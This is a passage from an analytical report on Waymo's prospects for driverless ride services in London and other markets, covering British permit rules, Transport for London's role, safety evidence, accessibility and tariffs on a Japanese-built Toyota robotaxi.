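Waymo planned a passenger pilot for April 2026 and a commercial service for September. It missed both dates, and by mid-September no company had permission to sell driverless rides in London, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

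People disagree about who is to blame for the delay. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that it was Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, because it had not produced guidelines for these services. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also pointed to arguments inside TfL, party politics at City Hall and the limits of the technology. TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she did not think TfL was "in a rush to get the guidelines out", and TfL still had no publication date for them when the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) came out in October.

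Uber and Wayve, Nissan's partners in Tokyo, were the first to carry paying passengers in London. They started on 3 September with a person at the wheel, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Kersley counted 12 cars at the launch. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that TfL licensed them as private hire vehicles, the British category for pre-booked cars with a driver. The driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is steering.

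Waymo could use the same route for the Toyota. A dozen bZ4Xs with licensed drivers would arguably fulfil the promise of "deployment to the United Kingdom", although the cars would not be robotaxis.

### The British rules, now and after 2027

The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent in May 2024, and the government is bringing it into force in stages. It started with passenger services so that companies could run small driverless pilots early. *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) took effect on 15 May. The government intends to have the whole act working in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). Until then, the government relies on a 2018 law to decide which cars can drive themselves.

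| Question | Pilot rules, since May 2026 | Full rules, intended for the second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the car drive itself safely and legally? | The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses it, and the transport secretary adds it to a list under the 2018 law | The government authorizes it under the 2024 act |
| Who answers for the driving system? | The permit holder and its partners | An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the software developer or the carmaker |
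| Who deals with problems during a ride? | The permit holder and its partners | A "no user-in-charge operator" |
| May the company carry passengers without a driver? | Yes, with a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) | Yes, with the same kind of permit |
| Does the local taxi authority have to agree? | Yes | Yes |

The Toyota will probably arrive under the full rules, since the companies plan to export it only after 2027. Waymo's Jaguars will need the pilot rules to carry passengers without a driver before then.

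A self-driving car must also meet the ordinary rules for road vehicles or be exempted from them. Wong, in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*, expects self-driving cars to need a Vehicle Special Order for now, which exempts them from rules that assume a driver. The applicant has to justify each exemption and show what will keep people safe instead. The bZ4X should need fewer exemptions than a car without a steering wheel, but it would still need some because nobody will be in the driver's seat.

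Waymo would submit plans with its permit application for running the service, handling crashes, protecting passengers and serving disabled people. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* tells applicants to expect a document review, a site visit and vehicle inspections. The VCA can assess the car at the same time, which should save some months.

The DVSA then asks TfL for consent. TfL has six weeks to reply, and if it doesn't, or if it refuses without written reasons, that counts as consent. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the act provides no specific right of appeal. A company that applied before TfL published its guidelines would be taking a considerable risk, so the lack of guidelines can delay a launch even though the law doesn't require them.

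Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. If Waymo got one for its Jaguars in January 2027, it would expire between January and July 2028, which is about the earliest that Toyotas might reach London. A permit covers only the vehicles and areas it specifies, so Waymo couldn't run the Toyota under a permit for the Jaguars, but it could apply for both models when that permit expires.

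TfL licenses taxis and private hire cars throughout Greater London, but expanding beyond that area would require more permissions. A service to Gatwick Airport, for example, would also need consent from Crawley, the borough where the airport is.

Under the full rules, Toyota and Waymo will have to settle who is responsible for what. Waymo is the natural choice to answer for the driving system because it writes and updates the software. Either Moove or Waymo could be the operator that responds when a car gets stuck. Toyota might prefer to be only the carmaker, but Waymo would need its help to show that each car still matched the approved design, because Toyota will have installed the hardware.

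### What carries over from Japan

Japan would mainly contribute the car itself, with the integration already worked out at Takaoka, and some experience of how the parts wear in taxi service. Japan and Britain both recognize many approvals under United Nations vehicle regulations, so Toyota should not have to repeat every test of the lights, brakes or seat belts. Britain would still decide separately whether to allow the car to drive itself in London.

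Most of the knowledge of British driving should come from the Jaguars in London, which are already recording junctions, bus lanes and roundabouts. Data from Tokyo can't replace this, because the city has hardly any roundabouts. Experience of driving on the left in Tokyo will still help, especially when it is recorded with the bZ4X's own sensors. As in Tokyo, Waymo would then have to check that what the software learned in the Jaguars also works in the Toyota.

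Police scenes can look different in another country, so Waymo's software has to recognize British police tape and obey British officers. One of Waymo's November recalls in the United States was for failing to keep following an officer's directions. Residents of Brent, in north-west London, raised concerns after a Waymo car "veered into an active crime scene" in Harlesden, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis*. Waymo was testing with people at the wheel, so the mistake may have been the driver's.

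Safety evidence will be harder to transfer to the United Kingdom than the car. The London Assembly was "unconvinced" that results from American cities would hold on London's complicated roads. Its doubt is reasonable, because Great Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or 0.5 per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would therefore probably be smaller there, as it would in Japan. A good record in Japan, where cars also drive on the left, would be relevant, but a year or two of data from a small fleet could not prove much about serious injuries.

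TfL formally does not have to judge whether a car drives safely, because the VCA and the DVSA do that. But it can consider traffic, accessibility and its own transport policy, which gives it plenty of grounds for refusal. The London Assembly's transport committee wants the government to give TfL the power to issue the permits as well. In August the committee said it would not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation "at this stage". Its opinion doesn't bind TfL, but it shows that Waymo still has a lot of persuading to do.

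Wheelchair access could be the Toyota's weakest point. The committee complained that the cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible and would have no driver to help people get in. All of London's black cabs can take a passenger in a wheelchair. The bZ4X's automatic doors and power liftgate would help someone who can fold a wheelchair and move to a seat, but Toyota has announced no ramp or space for a person who stays in the chair. Waymo could offer those passengers a different vehicle, as long as they didn't have to wait much longer for it.

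### Madrid, Munich, Toronto and the United States

Waymo has described its plans for these markets without mentioning the bZ4X, so whether the car would suit them can only be inferred. The tariffs in the table apply to cars that meet the origin rules of Japan's trade agreements, and they could change before any robotaxi ships.

| Market | Waymo's stage | Steering wheel | Tariff on a car from Japan | Vehicle standards |
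|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Supervised tests in London | Right | None | United Nations regulations and British approval |
| Germany | Plan for mapping and supervised tests, August 2026 | Left | None | United Nations regulations and EU approval |
| Spain | Groundwork in the Madrid region | Left | None | As in Germany |
| Canada | Groundwork in Toronto, with first riders hoped for in 2028 | Left | None | Canadian, similar to American |
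| United States | Driverless service in many cities | Left | 15% under a 2025 agreement | American, certified by the manufacturer |

A right-hand-drive robotaxi built for Japan could in principle drive itself around Madrid, but safety drivers would have a worse view when overtaking, the headlights would dazzle oncoming traffic, and the automated rear door might open on the traffic side. Toyota already sells left-hand-drive versions of the car in Europe and North America, but Takaoka would still need to design and test a left-hand-drive robotaxi, because the steering parts and some of the wiring change sides.

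A robotaxi could fail the origin rules even though an ordinary bZ4X passes. Under Japan's trade agreements with Britain and the EU, parts from elsewhere can generally make up no more than about 45% of a car's value. If the robotaxi costs 15 million yen and contains 3 million yen of Waymo hardware made outside Japan, that hardware alone makes up 20% of its value, and foreign battery cells or chips could take up much of the remaining allowance. A car that failed would face a 10% tariff, or about 1.5 million yen. Over the five-year life assumed earlier, the tariff would add only 8 yen per paid kilometre, so it would be unwelcome but not decisive.

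Germany may be the easiest of the left-hand-drive markets legally, because it has allowed Level 4 driving in approved areas since 2021. Waymo planned to begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The EU's 2022 common rules for driverless cars limited each type to 1,500 new vehicles a year. Even if that limit still applied, it would be enough for a first fleet in Munich or Madrid. However, the rumoured BMW might suit Waymo better in Germany than the bZ4X.

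Toronto is the only one of these foreign cities with a target year from Waymo, and that year, 2028, would fit the Toyota's export schedule. Toyota sells the same left-hand-drive version in Canada and the United States, so one North American robotaxi could probably serve both countries with small changes. Winter is a bigger obstacle, because snow covers lane markings and sensors, and heating the cabin drains the battery that also powers Waymo's computer. Operating in Tokyo and London would give Waymo little practice with either problem.

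The United States has by far the most Waymo passengers, but it looks like the worst place to send a car from Takaoka. A 15% tariff on a 15-million-yen robotaxi would be 2.25 million yen, or $15,000. Waymo can avoid that tariff by buying Hyundai's Georgia-built Ioniq 5. A Japanese-built car would avoid the main political objection to the Chinese-made Ojai, but Toyota would still have to check its software and electronics against the American connected-vehicle rule. The bZ4X would make sense there mainly as a backup, if Congress stopped Ojai imports and Hyundai couldn't supply enough cars.
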